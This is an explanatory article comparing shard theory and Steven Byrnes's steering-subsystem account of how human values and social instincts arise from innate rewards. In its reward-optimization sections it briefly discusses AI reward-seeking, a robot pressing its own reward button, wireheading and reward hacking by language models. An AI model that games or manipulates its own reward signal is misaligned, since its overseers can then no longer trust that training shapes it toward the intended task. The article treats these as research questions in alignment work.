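# Shard theory and steering-subsystem accounts of how human values form

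## The question and the ideas both accounts share

Shard theory and steering-subsystem accounts are two explanations of how people come to want what they want. Both come from AI alignment research, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Researchers in that field study people because they are the clearest example of intelligent learners that often end up caring about one another. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022, and Steven Byrnes is the main author of the steering-subsystem picture. The two accounts agree that innate rewards shape a brain that has to learn almost everything specific, but they disagree about how much of human kindness must already be built into those rewards.

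Suppose a woman finds a small boy crying alone in a railway station. She misses her train to stay with him until his father arrives. Nobody she knows is watching, she expects no thanks, and she will never see either of them again. If she still wants to help under those conditions, her wish is genuine care, meaning that she wants the boy's good for its own sake.

What had to be innate for that wish to arise? Her genes cannot have contained stations or timetables, and they probably did not contain the idea of a lost child. But something had to be there from the start, because a learner needs some source of better and worse. Byrnes (2026) illustrates this in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* with MuZero, a program that learns to play games by trial and error. If its programmers set every reward to zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never come to care about justice.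 The two accounts disagree about what the source of better and worse is in people.

### Rewards, credit and values

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a score, called the reward. The reward function is the rule that calculates the reward from the state of the learner and its surroundings. For a chess program, engineers write a rule that gives plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. In people the rule is innate. A hungry child gets a positive reward from tasting sugar and a negative one from burning a finger, even before learning what sugar or fire is.

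Credit assignment is the process that determines which of a learner's recent thoughts and movements to strengthen after a reward. The learner needs it because a reward is only a number and does not identify which of them led to it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives the example of going out for pizza. The taste of the first bite releases reward in the brain. Many thoughts led up to that bite, including the thought that it would be fun to see friends, the knowledge that the shop was nearby, and the routine for getting out a wallet at the till. Credit assignment picks out some of these as responsible, and they become more likely in similar situations.

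The brain's method for choosing which computations to strengthen may be quite crude. David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, suggests that an innate circuit could plausibly respond to a reward by strengthening whatever was running in the brain over the last 30 seconds, except what was already running just before that. This rule would also strengthen a stray twitch. Udell expects the twitch to fade because, unlike reaching for a lollipop, twitching does not reliably come before a reward.

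People can also learn without reward. They predict what they are about to see, hear or feel, compare the prediction with what happens, and adjust. This gives them a world model, a learned picture of how things are and what leads to what. The woman in the station uses hers when she foresees that the boy might wander towards the tracks.

Foresight alone does not make one future preferable to another. For that, a reinforcement learner builds up a learned value function, an estimate of how much reward lies ahead from a given situation. Write V(s) for the current estimate in situation s, r for the reward that follows, and s′ for the next situation. A standard rule, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate after each step:

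V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the speed of learning, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The term in brackets measures surprise, which is the reward received plus the future reward now expected, minus what the learner had expected. For example, a toddler walks into the kitchen, sees a lollipop and then tastes it, for a reward of 1. Assume that α = 0.5 and γ = 1, that all estimates start at 0, and that the episode ends with the taste. After the first visit, the estimate for the sight of the lollipop is 0.5. After the second, it is 0.75, and the estimate for the kitchen has risen to 0.25. The innate reward for sugar has now given walking into the kitchen some appeal, although the child has never tasted anything sweet at that moment and no gene describes the room.

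In shard theory a value, as distinct from a value function, is any contextual influence on decisions, meaning anything that affects a person's choices in some situations and not in others. A commenter on Udell's overview defended this very wide use of the word, counting as a value a reluctance to take COVID tests that had grown out of a positive result and the lonely isolation that followed. Byrnes would call most such things desires, which matches ordinary English. A shard is a set of these influences that grew from similar past rewards.

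Turner's essay mainly argues that values in this sense need not be about reward. For example, a trainer might press a reward button each time a robot drops rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was going on in the robot at that moment, which mostly concerned rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out what the button does, but training has not made it want to press the button. If it wants to tidy, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would make it care about buttons. If this carries over to people, a woman whose earliest rewards were food and warmth could end up wanting a stranger's child to be safe, and not merely wanting to feel good about having helped.

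How far it carries over is unsettled. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection from the writer Gwern that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimize for reward. In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust behaviour directly from reward and do not plan with a world model. People do plan, so the essay alone cannot settle the human case, although Turner thinks its main lessons extend to learners that plan. Turner also grants that people care about pleasure to some degree, and guesses that most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

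### Three assumptions in common

Shard theory makes three assumptions about the brain. The cortex, the large folded sheet on the brain's outside, starts life locally random. The brain trains itself by predicting its own sensory input. It also does reinforcement learning from hard-coded rewards. Udell's example of a newborn shows all three working together. The baby's cortex at first puts out random commands, and one day a lollipop ends up on his tongue. Hardwired circuitry below the cortex responds to the sugar and strengthens what the cortex had just been doing. Meanwhile, the baby keeps guessing what lies at the edge of his vision before he looks at it. This predictive training matters because rewards are too rare to build a capable mind on their own.

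Byrnes accepts close versions of all three assumptions. First, he holds that the cortex learns from scratch. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2022) compares it to an artificial neural network with random initial settings, or to a blank flash drive, which becomes useful only as it fills up. He extends the claim to the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex that helps choose actions, and to the cerebellum at the back of the head. Second, he holds that the cortex builds its world model by predicting sensory input. Third, his follow-up post *Two subsystems* (2022) traces the rewards to what he calls innate drives, which ultimately make some things attractive in themselves and others repellent.

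The word "locally" matters because neither account describes the newborn brain as a blank slate. Genes lay out the large-scale wiring, so that signals from the eyes reach one region and signals from the ears another. They also set the rules by which connections change, and how fast each region learns at each age. Byrnes says his hypothesis would still hold if there were 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex. Genes leave the fine detail open. Within a cluster of a few dozen neighbouring cells, chance largely determines which cell connects to which nearby input, and experience then determines what the connections come to represent. As support, Byrnes notes that genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a learning centre of the brain.

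This assumption has serious support but is not settled. Byrnes counts many computational neuroscientists on his side, and cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that cortical control of the eyes, face and limbs is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would mostly reject the assumption, because they hold that the cortex comes with evolved modules for particular tasks. A commenter under the same post objected more specifically that animals raised with their eyelids sewn shut still have cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles, which looks like unlearned content. Byrnes allows for learning before birth, possibly from spontaneous waves of activity in the retina that serve as practice data. This would weaken the objection, but it would also make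 the hypothesis harder to test, because a behaviour present at birth could still have been learned. Byrnes says most of his confidence comes from how many facts about the brain he has been able to explain using this assumption, which is hard for an outsider to evaluate.

This matters because if the cortex came with a built-in concept of a child in distress, evolution could have attached a reward to that concept directly, and the example of the woman in the station would not be especially puzzling.

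### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents this idea to general readers and calls the result a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature.

| | Learning Subsystem | Steering Subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Cortex (with the hippocampus and part of the amygdala), striatum in a broad sense, cerebellum | Hypothalamus and brainstem, with some small neighbouring structures |
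| Share of brain volume | Over 90% (cortex and striatum about 80%, cerebellum about 10%) | Under 10% |
| At the start of life | An innate layout and learning rules, but no useful content | Working circuits |
| What it supplies | World model, plans, learned desires | Rewards and other training signals, innate reactions |

The percentages are Byrnes's own rough estimates. He put the learning share at 96% until July 2024, when he lowered it after deciding that the pallidum and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, did not clearly belong in the learning part. Shard theorists divide the brain less precisely. Udell places the trained learner in the cortex and the hardwired rewards below it, whereas Byrnes counts the striatum and cerebellum, which also lie below the cortex, among the parts that learn.

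The Steering Subsystem sometimes acts on its own. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an incoming bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. This suits a danger that could kill a mouse before it learned from experience. The Steering Subsystem can also adjust itself in narrow ways. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. Byrnes regards this as adjusting a single setting, which is far more limited than the open-ended learning in the cortex.

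The Steering Subsystem is named for its other job, which is to steer what the cortex learns to pursue. Human and squirrel cortexes run broadly similar learning algorithms, yet humans learn to pursue careers and squirrels learn to store nuts. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes attributes most of this difference to the rewards that reach the cortex from below. The squirrel's brainstem might send up a reward for burying nuts in autumn, and the human's a reward for high social status. He warns that this is an oversimplification, and the status example shows why. The Steering Subsystem has its own crude processing of sight, sound, taste and smell, but it has no direct access to what the cortex has learned. Popularity, debt and soy sauce are all learned concepts, so anyone who proposes an innate reward for popularity must explain how a brainstem circuit could detect it.

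### Who proposed what, and when

Byrnes published his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* weekly from January 2022, according to his note at its halfway point, and announced its end in May, after fifteen posts. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human abilities. "Brain-like" AGI would learn and choose on the same principles as the brain.) The shard theory posts began later, in July. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collects twelve of them, written with Charles Foster and Logan Smith. Turner's essay on reward appeared on 25 July, Udell's overview in August, and the central statement, *The shard theory of human values*, at the start of September.

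The September essay links to Byrnes's post on learning from scratch, and Udell thanks Byrnes for feedback, so the two accounts' shared claims about the brain should not count as independent findings.

Both sides have since revised their work. In November 2022, Turner withdrew the claim that reward in policy gradient methods always reinforces the preceding computations, but kept the weaker claim that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The note narrowing the essay's scope was added in 2023. Byrnes published a sketch of how human social instincts might work in November 2024 and two essays on particular social rewards in 2025. His January 2026 revision of the series keeps its central claim that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem.

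### The open question

Shard theorists could accept much of that last sentence, because the word "indirectly" is broad. The open question is how specific the innate reward must be for people to end up caring about others.

At one extreme, the woman's brain came with rewards for food, warmth and touch, and a dislike of loud noise. Other people supplied the good things and took away the bad ones, so she came to care about people much as the toddler came to like the kitchen, though her caring was richer and lasted. At the other extreme, she has a social instinct, which is an innate reaction or drive that concerns other people or animals. Evolution shaped this instinct to make another person's distress unpleasant to her in itself. Byrnes is closer to the second extreme, and lists social instincts as the basis of altruism, love, guilt and the sense of justice. Pope and Turner are closer to the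 first, and describe contextual values as growing out of simple rewards.

Many positions lie between the two, and some of shard theory's own examples fall there. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a researcher, describes a person whose reward centre activates at the sight of a friend's smile. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke, and a lasting influence in favour of friendship forms. But a reward for smiles is already a reward about other people. Either an innate circuit recognises smiles, or the smile became appealing earlier by being paired with something else, such as milk. The lost boy is a harder case than the friend, because he is not smiling and has never given the woman anything.

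## Shard theory: how simple rewards could grow context-bound values

*The shard theory of human values*, Pope and Turner's September 2022 essay, starts with a story about a baby and a pouch of apple juice. They admit that the story is speculative, but they tell it in detail because they think the same process, with other rewards, produces most of what adults care about.

### From sugar to juice

Suppose the genes build a single reward circuit. It receives signals from the taste buds and signals about the body's need for food, and it releases a reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The circuit has no information about pouches, apples or fridges.

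One day the baby grabs a pouch that happens to be within reach and gets some juice into her mouth. The reward strengthens whatever her brain had just been doing. After a few repetitions she has learned roughly this rule: if there is a pouch in the middle of the visual field, move an arm towards it. Although learned, the rule works like a reflex, so a pouch behind her doesn't trigger it.

Meanwhile, constant prediction is giving her a world model, which eventually includes the pouch even after she has looked away. When she happens to turn round and see the pouch, the old rule leads her to drink. Credit assignment then also strengthens turning round when her world model places juice behind her. Her behaviour now depends on what she believes, rather than only on what she can see. Her genes could not have attached anything to the belief that there is juice behind her, because that belief has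 no fixed place in the brain, but in this account she learns to turn round without any such genetic link.

Planning develops in the same way. The baby has already learned to predict what her movements do, and a rule such as "if this movement would bring a pouch into view, make it" uses those predictions. The rule gets stronger when following it leads to juice. Many years later, she can plan further ahead, for example by putting juice on a shopping list.

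*Shard theory is it true for humans* (2024) compares the theory with what psychologists know about learning. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to particular cues. It also finds that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less local than Pope and Turner suppose. A child who gives up meat after one conversation about where it comes from might be an example, because her values change for every meal at once, without a separate reward in each situation.

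By the time the baby can plan, other rewards have produced other influences, and these can conflict. A baby who kept switching between the juice and a friendly adult would get neither, so dithering tends to go unrewarded. Pope and Turner call the process of settling on one plan "bidding". When the juice shard is active, it raises the chance of plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, and may lower the chance of others. Bidding is shorthand for these effects on a shared decision, and doesn't require anything in the brain to run an auction. Neuroscientists describe a similar arrangement in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Different regions of its pallium, the forerunner of the cortex, each promote one behaviour, such as fleeing or sucking onto a rock. The striatum allows the most strongly promoted behaviour and suppresses the rest. This resemblance supports the idea that shards compete,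 but it isn't evidence that they grew from rewards.

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that values lie both in which plans come to mind and in how people compare them. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters, not of an explosion that would throw her body clear, although that would also get her out. So a shard can affect a choice before any bidding starts, because the rival plan never comes up. Pope concedes that many habits of thought would count as values on this definition, including a wish to save effort. He thinks social approval and a person's own endorsement largely determine which of these habits people call their values.

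Udell extends the idea of competition between shards by modelling the larger ones as parties to a negotiation. In one example, a student who dislikes their own egotistic streak turns down a prestigious law school because years there would keep rewarding the streak until it dominated. He also describes a drinker who carefully avoids bars but binges after coming across alcohol, because the situation activates a different shard. A person with one fixed set of preferences would have no reason to behave in either way, so the examples favour some kind of divided, context-dependent motivation, though they do not show where the separate motivations came from.

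### Why the value attaches to juice

The baby could in principle have come to value the firing of her sugar circuit instead. Pope and Turner think this is unlikely, for the same reason that the rubbish-collecting robot need not want its button pressed. Credit assignment strengthened computations about pouches, arms and turning round. A rule like "if this would set off my reward circuit, do it" played no part in what she did, so credit assignment did not strengthen it.

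Years later, someone offers her a wire that will stimulate the circuit directly, which writers on AI call wireheading. She understands that the reward would be enormous, but she also foresees that with the wire she would stop bothering with juice, her friends and her dog. The influences that grew around those things therefore weigh against the plan. Udell explains the avoidance of heroin in the same way. People can predict that it would massively strengthen one shard at the expense of everything else they care about, so they refuse while their other values can still affect the decision.

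In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner generalizes this, claiming that trained agents, for the most part, do not pursue reward. If the robot always works in a blue room, its successes coincide with blue walls just as they coincide with reward, but few people would expect it to value blue walls as a result. By the same reasoning, the fact that its successes coincide with reward is not enough to expect it to value reward.

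One objection is that, for some algorithms, proofs guarantee that the learner ends up behaving in the way that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for instance, estimates the future reward from every situation and passes high estimates back to the situations that lead there. If cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the learner would eventually set off to get it. Turner replies that the conditions these proofs require don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly die.

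Turner allows that people could also come to value reward itself. If a diner keeps thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be, that thought occurs just before the reward arrives, so credit assignment can strengthen it too. He expects such values to be secondary and relatively weak.

In a discussion of Turner's essay, Byrnes suggested softening "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily". He argued that after a few successes, a learner might want the task done, the reward, or both, and that it is generally hard to predict which. He does agree that a learner that has come to want the task, and can foresee situations that would change its wants, can avoid them, much as he avoids addictive drugs. Another participant objected that doing the task and getting the reward almost always differ slightly, so a learner that aimed at reward would keep doing slightly better. Byrnes answered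 that other features of the learning algorithm can outweigh such a small advantage.

The weaker version seems the safer claim to make about people. Most people avoid heroin, but that has more than one explanation. A commenter under Turner's December 2025 follow-up, *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, thinks many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably, and that they avoid drugs largely because drugs are a bad way to get reward in the long run. Another commenter points to obesity and blames foods far more rewarding than anything people ate before the twentieth century. Turner himself guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza over the pizza itself, which fits awkwardly with his definition of a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers the reward to the pizza. The guess and the definition are consistent only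 if pleasure differs from the brain's reward signal. Turner thinks it does, but says he does not know how the two are related.

Gwern's objection is strongest when applied to people, because a planner that knows where its rewards come from can aim at them directly. But according to shard theory, being able to do this doesn't make the planner want to, and that motive has to grow out of earlier rewards like any other.

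In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two requirements for whatever plays the role of reward in people. It should be simple enough to be an innate signal that drives learning, and it should be something people are basically trying to achieve. Shard theory drops the second requirement.

Turner has since revised part of the argument. He used to reason that learners acquire other goals before they have any concept of reward, so reward-seeking develops too late to become their main goal. His 2025 follow-up still finds this plausible for people, who care about friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. He no longer accepts it for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and he now considers reward-seeking in AI more likely than he did in 2022. Even so, he predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.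 A published result would prove him wrong if it showed a system that tries to influence its own reward signal and chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time.

### From smiles to children

To extend the juice example to values about people, Pope and Turner suggest two more crude innate mechanisms. One is a circuit below the cortex that roughly detects smiles and releases a reward. The other draws attention to things with relatively large eyes, which small children have. If an adult helps a child find her parents at a fair and the child smiles, credit assignment strengthens the decisions that led to the smile. Looking after children's safety and making them happy both tend to come before smiles, so influences in favour of each should grow.

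Shard theory can therefore explain the case of the lost boy without an innate circuit that recognises he is lost. He resembles children who did smile at the woman, so the influences that grew around those children now apply to him.

The account is weakest in explaining which correlates of smiles a learner comes to value. Handing out sweets and pulling faces also come before smiles, and the smile detector gives no more reward for keeping a child safe than for these easier methods. Udell would answer that a learner picks up many such proxies at once, and plenty of adults do enjoy pulling faces at babies. But a parent will also hold a screaming child still for a vaccination. A shard theorist can explain this by the parent's foresight and the many other rewards in the parent's history, but that explanation relies on much more than a smile detector.

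The story predicts that care should be strongest face to face, because that is how most of the rewarded episodes happened. Pope and Turner apply this to Peter Singer's thought experiment about a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people would ruin an expensive suit to save the child, but few give the same sum to save a child far away. Seeing a child in danger is much more like the situations in which the caring grew than knowing that a distant child exists. Turner makes the same point in a later summary on his website, with the example of a friend called Bill, whom you probably care about more when you can see him.

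A small calculation illustrates the idea. The numbers are invented and do not come from Pope and Turner. Let x₁ be 1 if a child is in view and 0 otherwise, let x₂ be 1 if the person knows of a child in need, and let the chance of helping be

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

Both weights start at 0, so at first the chance of helping, P, is 0.5 whichever cues are present. Each time helping brings a reward of 1, the weight of every cue present rises by 1 − P (a learning rate of 1). If both cues are present the first time, each weight rises to 0.5. If both are present again the second time, P is about 0.73, so each weight rises by another 0.27 to about 0.77.

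| Rewarded acts, both cues present | Chance of helping with both cues | Chance with "knows of a child" alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The person has become more willing to help children they cannot see, without ever being rewarded for it, though they are still more willing to help children in view. But in the last row, after enough practice, the chance of helping at a distance is also high, whereas most people give little to distant children throughout their lives. To keep a wide gap between helping near and distant children, the model needs an added factor, such as drawbacks that people learn to associate with giving to strangers they never see.

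Pope and Turner explain scope insensitivity in the same way. People's willingness to pay to protect children rises much more slowly than the number of children at risk. Pope and Turner argue that people came to care through encounters with one person at a time, and that nothing in those encounters would have taught them to care in proportion to a number. They offer this as an alternative to the usual explanation, which is that people are bad at multiplying feelings.

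Pope and Turner also discuss Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks. In Pope and Turner's account, people learn to obey around parents and teachers, and an authority figure running an official procedure triggers that learned obedience. Obedience varied with the situation in Milgram's experiments, which fits a theory that values depend on context. About 65% of volunteers went to the highest shock when the victim was in another room, about 30% when they had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate, and about 20% when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. Pope and Turner acknowledge that they could not have predicted these rates. Many theories of obedience would also predict the direction of the changes, so the experiments are weak evidence for shard theory.

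### What the authors leave unexplained

Someone who sends a drunken text and feels embarrassed the next morning becomes less likely to do it again. Something in the brain has apparently penalized the behavior, but it is unclear what detected that the text was embarrassing. Evolution could not have prepared a circuit for text messages, and nothing unpleasant happened to the person's skin or taste buds. Pope and Turner say they do not understand how this works. Romantic jealousy raises the same problem, since it can start from a mere belief about where a partner spent the evening.

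These gaps are awkward because embarrassment and jealousy are social feelings, and the dispute with Byrnes is about social feelings. If the brain can produce a penalty in response to a text message, it may also be able to produce one in response to a stranger's distress. Care for the lost boy might then come more from that mechanism than from smiles.

Shard theory also doesn't fully explain learned reinforcers such as money and praise, which can train new behaviour even though money isn't specified in the genome. The learned value function partly explains this, because reaching a situation with better prospects than expected is a pleasant surprise that can strengthen the behaviour that led there. But the estimated value of praise should fade if praise never leads to any innate reward. Shard theory does not settle whether praise keeps its appeal in that case, or why it would.

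Children also copy people around them, often without any obvious reward, and Pope and Turner give no detailed account of imitation. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) offers a rival theory that gives imitation a central role. It proposes that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn from others' speech through prediction rather than reward. These concepts affect behaviour partly through low-level rewards and partly because people copy what others do or approve of. This would explain how someone can come to value democracy or chastity without having been rewarded for either. The theory is less useful for explaining the example of the baby and the juice, and a child's urge to copy some people more than others might itself need an innate source.

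Udell sketches an account of moral reflection, a topic the original essay barely covers. He suggests that shards look for a common rule that gives each shard what it favours in the situations that shard covers, and that people experience this as testing moral theories against their intuitions. The rule's implications in unfamiliar situations are then more or less accidental. He also admits that shard theory has no good account of why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they age. An older person may realise years later that a decision was wrong, without any penalty at that moment, and a crude circuit below the cortex should not benefit from the person's improved understanding.

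### Whether the theory fits any behaviour

Pope and Turner argue that shard theory does not explain everything. It can seem to, because it explains each value by a person's past rewards, and nobody has a record of those rewards. As a test, they make up a claim that people become more timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, and they find no history of rewards that could have produced this tendency.

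One unconvinced reader argued that because sunflowers resemble other parts of nature, and people associate nature with calm and with being away from work, people might form a shard for timidity in natural surroundings. This explanation is a bit of a stretch, but no more so than some of those in the essay. Pope and Turner also already knew that the sunflower claim was false when they started. A better test would take a surprising claim that nobody yet knew to be true or false, and derive the answer from people's past rewards.

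When another reader asked for falsifiable predictions, Turner said the best way to falsify the theory was to disprove its assumptions. He said shard theory would probably be wrong about most human values if the brain did not do reinforcement learning, or if the cortex largely came with evolved modules. He added that the theory permits a wide range of values, as it should, because people's values vary widely. These assumptions do make the theory falsifiable, but Byrnes shares both of them, so testing them would not favour shard theory over his account.

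Turner later wrote that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake, because it did not yet make precise predictions. Udell calls it a research programme and says it will probably not pan out. One critic called it a new description of an assumption many machine-learning researchers already hold, that a neural network is a collection of rules of thumb. Turner answered that shard theory also concerns how these rules interlock and develop into intelligent planning.

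Researchers can address this problem by studying learners whose rewards are on record. Turner eventually gave up most theoretical writing to run such experiments, beginning with a network trained to solve mazes. In people, a natural experiment might be to study grandparents who know a grandchild almost entirely through letters or telephone calls. If shard theory is right, a letter or a voice should move them more than it moves other people, and the sight of a child should move them less.

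## Steering-subsystem accounts: how evolved social instincts could shape values

Shard theory has no explanation for why someone feels embarrassed the morning after sending a drunken text. Byrnes has worked on much the same problem since 2019, and he sets out his answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (first posted in 2024, last revised in May 2026). In his account, embarrassment depends on the Steering Subsystem, which has no concept of a text message. The paper tries to explain how an innate circuit could still react to one.

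### Innate reactions to learned ideas

Everything a person knows about texts, friends and insults is in the learned world model, and genes don't label its contents. Yet some of these unlabelled patterns have to trigger innate reactions, and quite precisely. For example, hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you're cute can feel very different from hearing that Fang does, although both messages use the same kinds of sounds and ideas. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

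Genes can't wire the right neurons to the reaction, because chance and experience determine which neurons come to represent Xiu. Learning could make the connection, but only with a signal to learn from. In Byrnes's 2022 essay *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid. For a brain to learn that such remarks should sting, some signal has to mark them as bad, and Byrnes asks what calculates that signal. He concedes that the problem may have no solution, in which case the cortex does not learn from scratch.

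The problem would be much easier if people cared about others' opinions only because approval brings food and help. Byrnes thinks the wish for admiration is innate, partly because children want it very early, even when nothing else seems to depend on it. He would also rather hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. Finally, people differ widely in how much they want admiration, as they do in innate traits like sensitivity to pain. If they learned to want it only because it was useful, he would expect less variation, since almost everyone learns useful habits like scratching an itch with their fingernails. These arguments are suggestive at best. Small children depend on adults' goodwill for nearly everything, so they could also learn very early to want approval.

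### Detectors and predictors

Byrnes starts with crude innate detectors. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, responds to simple patterns of shape and movement. A circuit there that reacts to spiders will also react to centipedes, and will miss an odd-looking spider that keeps still. Nearly all animals mate with, fight or look after members of their own species, so Byrnes is confident that they have detectors for them. In people, these would respond to faces, voices, touch and the way someone walks. He proposes that they all trigger a "social attention reflex", a fast, involuntary change in attention. (Until April 2026 he called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of one's own species.)

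But people also tense up when someone tells them there is a spider behind them. Byrnes explains this with learned predictors, which he also calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict a particular signal in the Steering Subsystem. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who has helped to popularize Byrnes's work, describes one in his interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. When something small and dark skitters towards a person, an innate circuit makes them flinch. The predictor learns what was active in the world model just before the flinch. Eventually the word "spider" alone activates the predictor.

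The simplest textbook rule for a predictor like this is:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η (y − ŷ) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of concept i, wᵢ is its weight in the prediction, ŷ is the predicted reaction and y is the actual one. The learning rate, η, sets how much each mistake changes the weights. Byrnes does not commit to an exact formula. He adds that the prediction can set off the reaction, which is why people get jumpy when they hear about a spider they can't see. Similarly, thinking of an absent friend can trigger the social attention reflex.

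The Steering Subsystem can control what a predictor learns by changing its learning rate, η. Goslings follow whatever suitable object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, which is usually their mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude visual detector trains a "mommy" predictor during those hours, and that η then drops permanently to zero, so the predictor continues to recognise the mother and later experience cannot retrain it. He offers this as practice in thinking about such circuits, and has not checked it closely against research on geese.

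### Reading a feeling as someone else's

The cortex also receives signals from inside the body (interoception) and learns concepts such as stress and pleasure from them. A predictor can learn which of these concepts go with a given innate signal. Byrnes calls such a predictor an interoceptive concept finder and compares it to a linear probe, a simple tool that AI researchers train to detect what a neural network is representing. The predictor gives the Steering Subsystem limited information about what a person is thinking.

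The concept finder has to learn at the right moments. Someone absorbed in a novel about a furious man may feel only mildly annoyed, or nothing at all. If the concept finder learned then, it would pair the idea of fury with the wrong bodily state. Byrnes therefore proposes that the learning rate, η, is above zero only while people are paying attention to their own bodily feelings.

Now suppose Zoe walks in, smiling. Seeing her triggers the social attention reflex, which briefly turns the observer's attention away from their own body. Their concepts for feelings no longer have to match what they feel, so they settle into whatever best fits the rest of the thought, which is about Zoe. The observer has learned that smiling goes with pleasure, so her smile weakly activates the concept of pleasure, and the concept finder responds. A gate, open only during the reflex, passes this response to circuits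 that react to other people's feelings, all within a fraction of a second.

This is Byrnes's solution to the symbol grounding problem, at least for feelings. Genes only have to specify the reflex, the gate and when the predictor learns, so they don't have to identify Zoe or even the concept of pleasure.

Turning off learning at these moments also stops the response from fading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smile activates the pleasure concept at a strength of 0.3 and that this concept has a weight of 1. The predicted pleasure is then 0.3, but the observer's own pleasure is 0. The predictor also has an input that is active whenever the thought is about someone else, with a strength of 1 and a starting weight of 0. With η at 0, the prediction would stay at 0.3. With η at 0.5, the rule above would cut it to 0.14 after one smile and 0.03 after three, and the response would be nearly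 gone because the predictor had correctly learned that Zoe's pleasure is not the observer's own.

Byrnes infers that social instincts can react directly to what people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think. For example, no innate circuit responds to saxophones, so none can make use of the fact that Zoe is looking at one. He also distinguishes these brief readings of feelings from ordinary empathy, which lasts longer and makes the observer's own feelings match the other person's. A brief reading of someone's pain can lead to a cruel reaction just as easily as a kind one.

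### The compassion and spite circuit

Whether the reaction is kind or cruel depends on what Byrnes calls the friend-or-enemy setting. If the other person counts as a friend, their apparent pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is unpleasant. If they count as an enemy, the signs reverse. The strength of the reaction depends on a momentary jump in physiological arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. A neighbour and a boss may both be friends, but the boss's mood usually affects people more. Roughly:

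reward = stakes × side × apparent feeling

"Side" is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The formula omits some of Byrnes's suspicions, including that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four streams of reward, based on whether the other person is on your side and whether they are thinking about you.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
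|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: you want them to like you and be impressed by you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with them |

Byrnes argues that one circuit could produce both kindness and the wish to be admired. He says the circuit is most active when someone makes eye contact, starts a conversation or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. If their pleasure is rewarding mainly at such times, you will learn to want them to be pleased with you.

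A reader asked how an innate circuit could tell that Zoe was trying to get someone's attention. Byrnes replied that it doesn't need to, because people react innately to loud, high or nearby sounds, and Zoe has learned from experience how to trigger those reactions.

Byrnes's impression is that kindness and the wish for admiration vary fairly independently from person to person, though people with more of one should tend to have more of the other if both have the same source. He suggests that the balance depends on when the circuit fires. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly at all to people in the background would mostly learn to seek admiration. He thinks many autistic people may be the opposite, because they notice people readily but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. He also guesses that extraverts and thrill-seekers care more about status relative to compassion,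 but he hasn't checked.

### A friend and a rival stub a toe

Suppose your friend Nadia stubs her toe on a step and yelps. Her voice triggers the social attention reflex. You have stubbed your own toe before, so the concept of pain becomes active even though your foot is fine. The concept finder responds, the signal passes through the gate, and because Nadia is a friend, you get a negative reward.

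Ordinary credit assignment then makes the thought of Nadia in pain unpleasant in itself. If you fetch ice and she relaxes, your discomfort lifts, which makes you more likely to fetch ice again and perhaps to warn her about the step next time. Looking away would also have ended the discomfort, so you could learn to do that instead.

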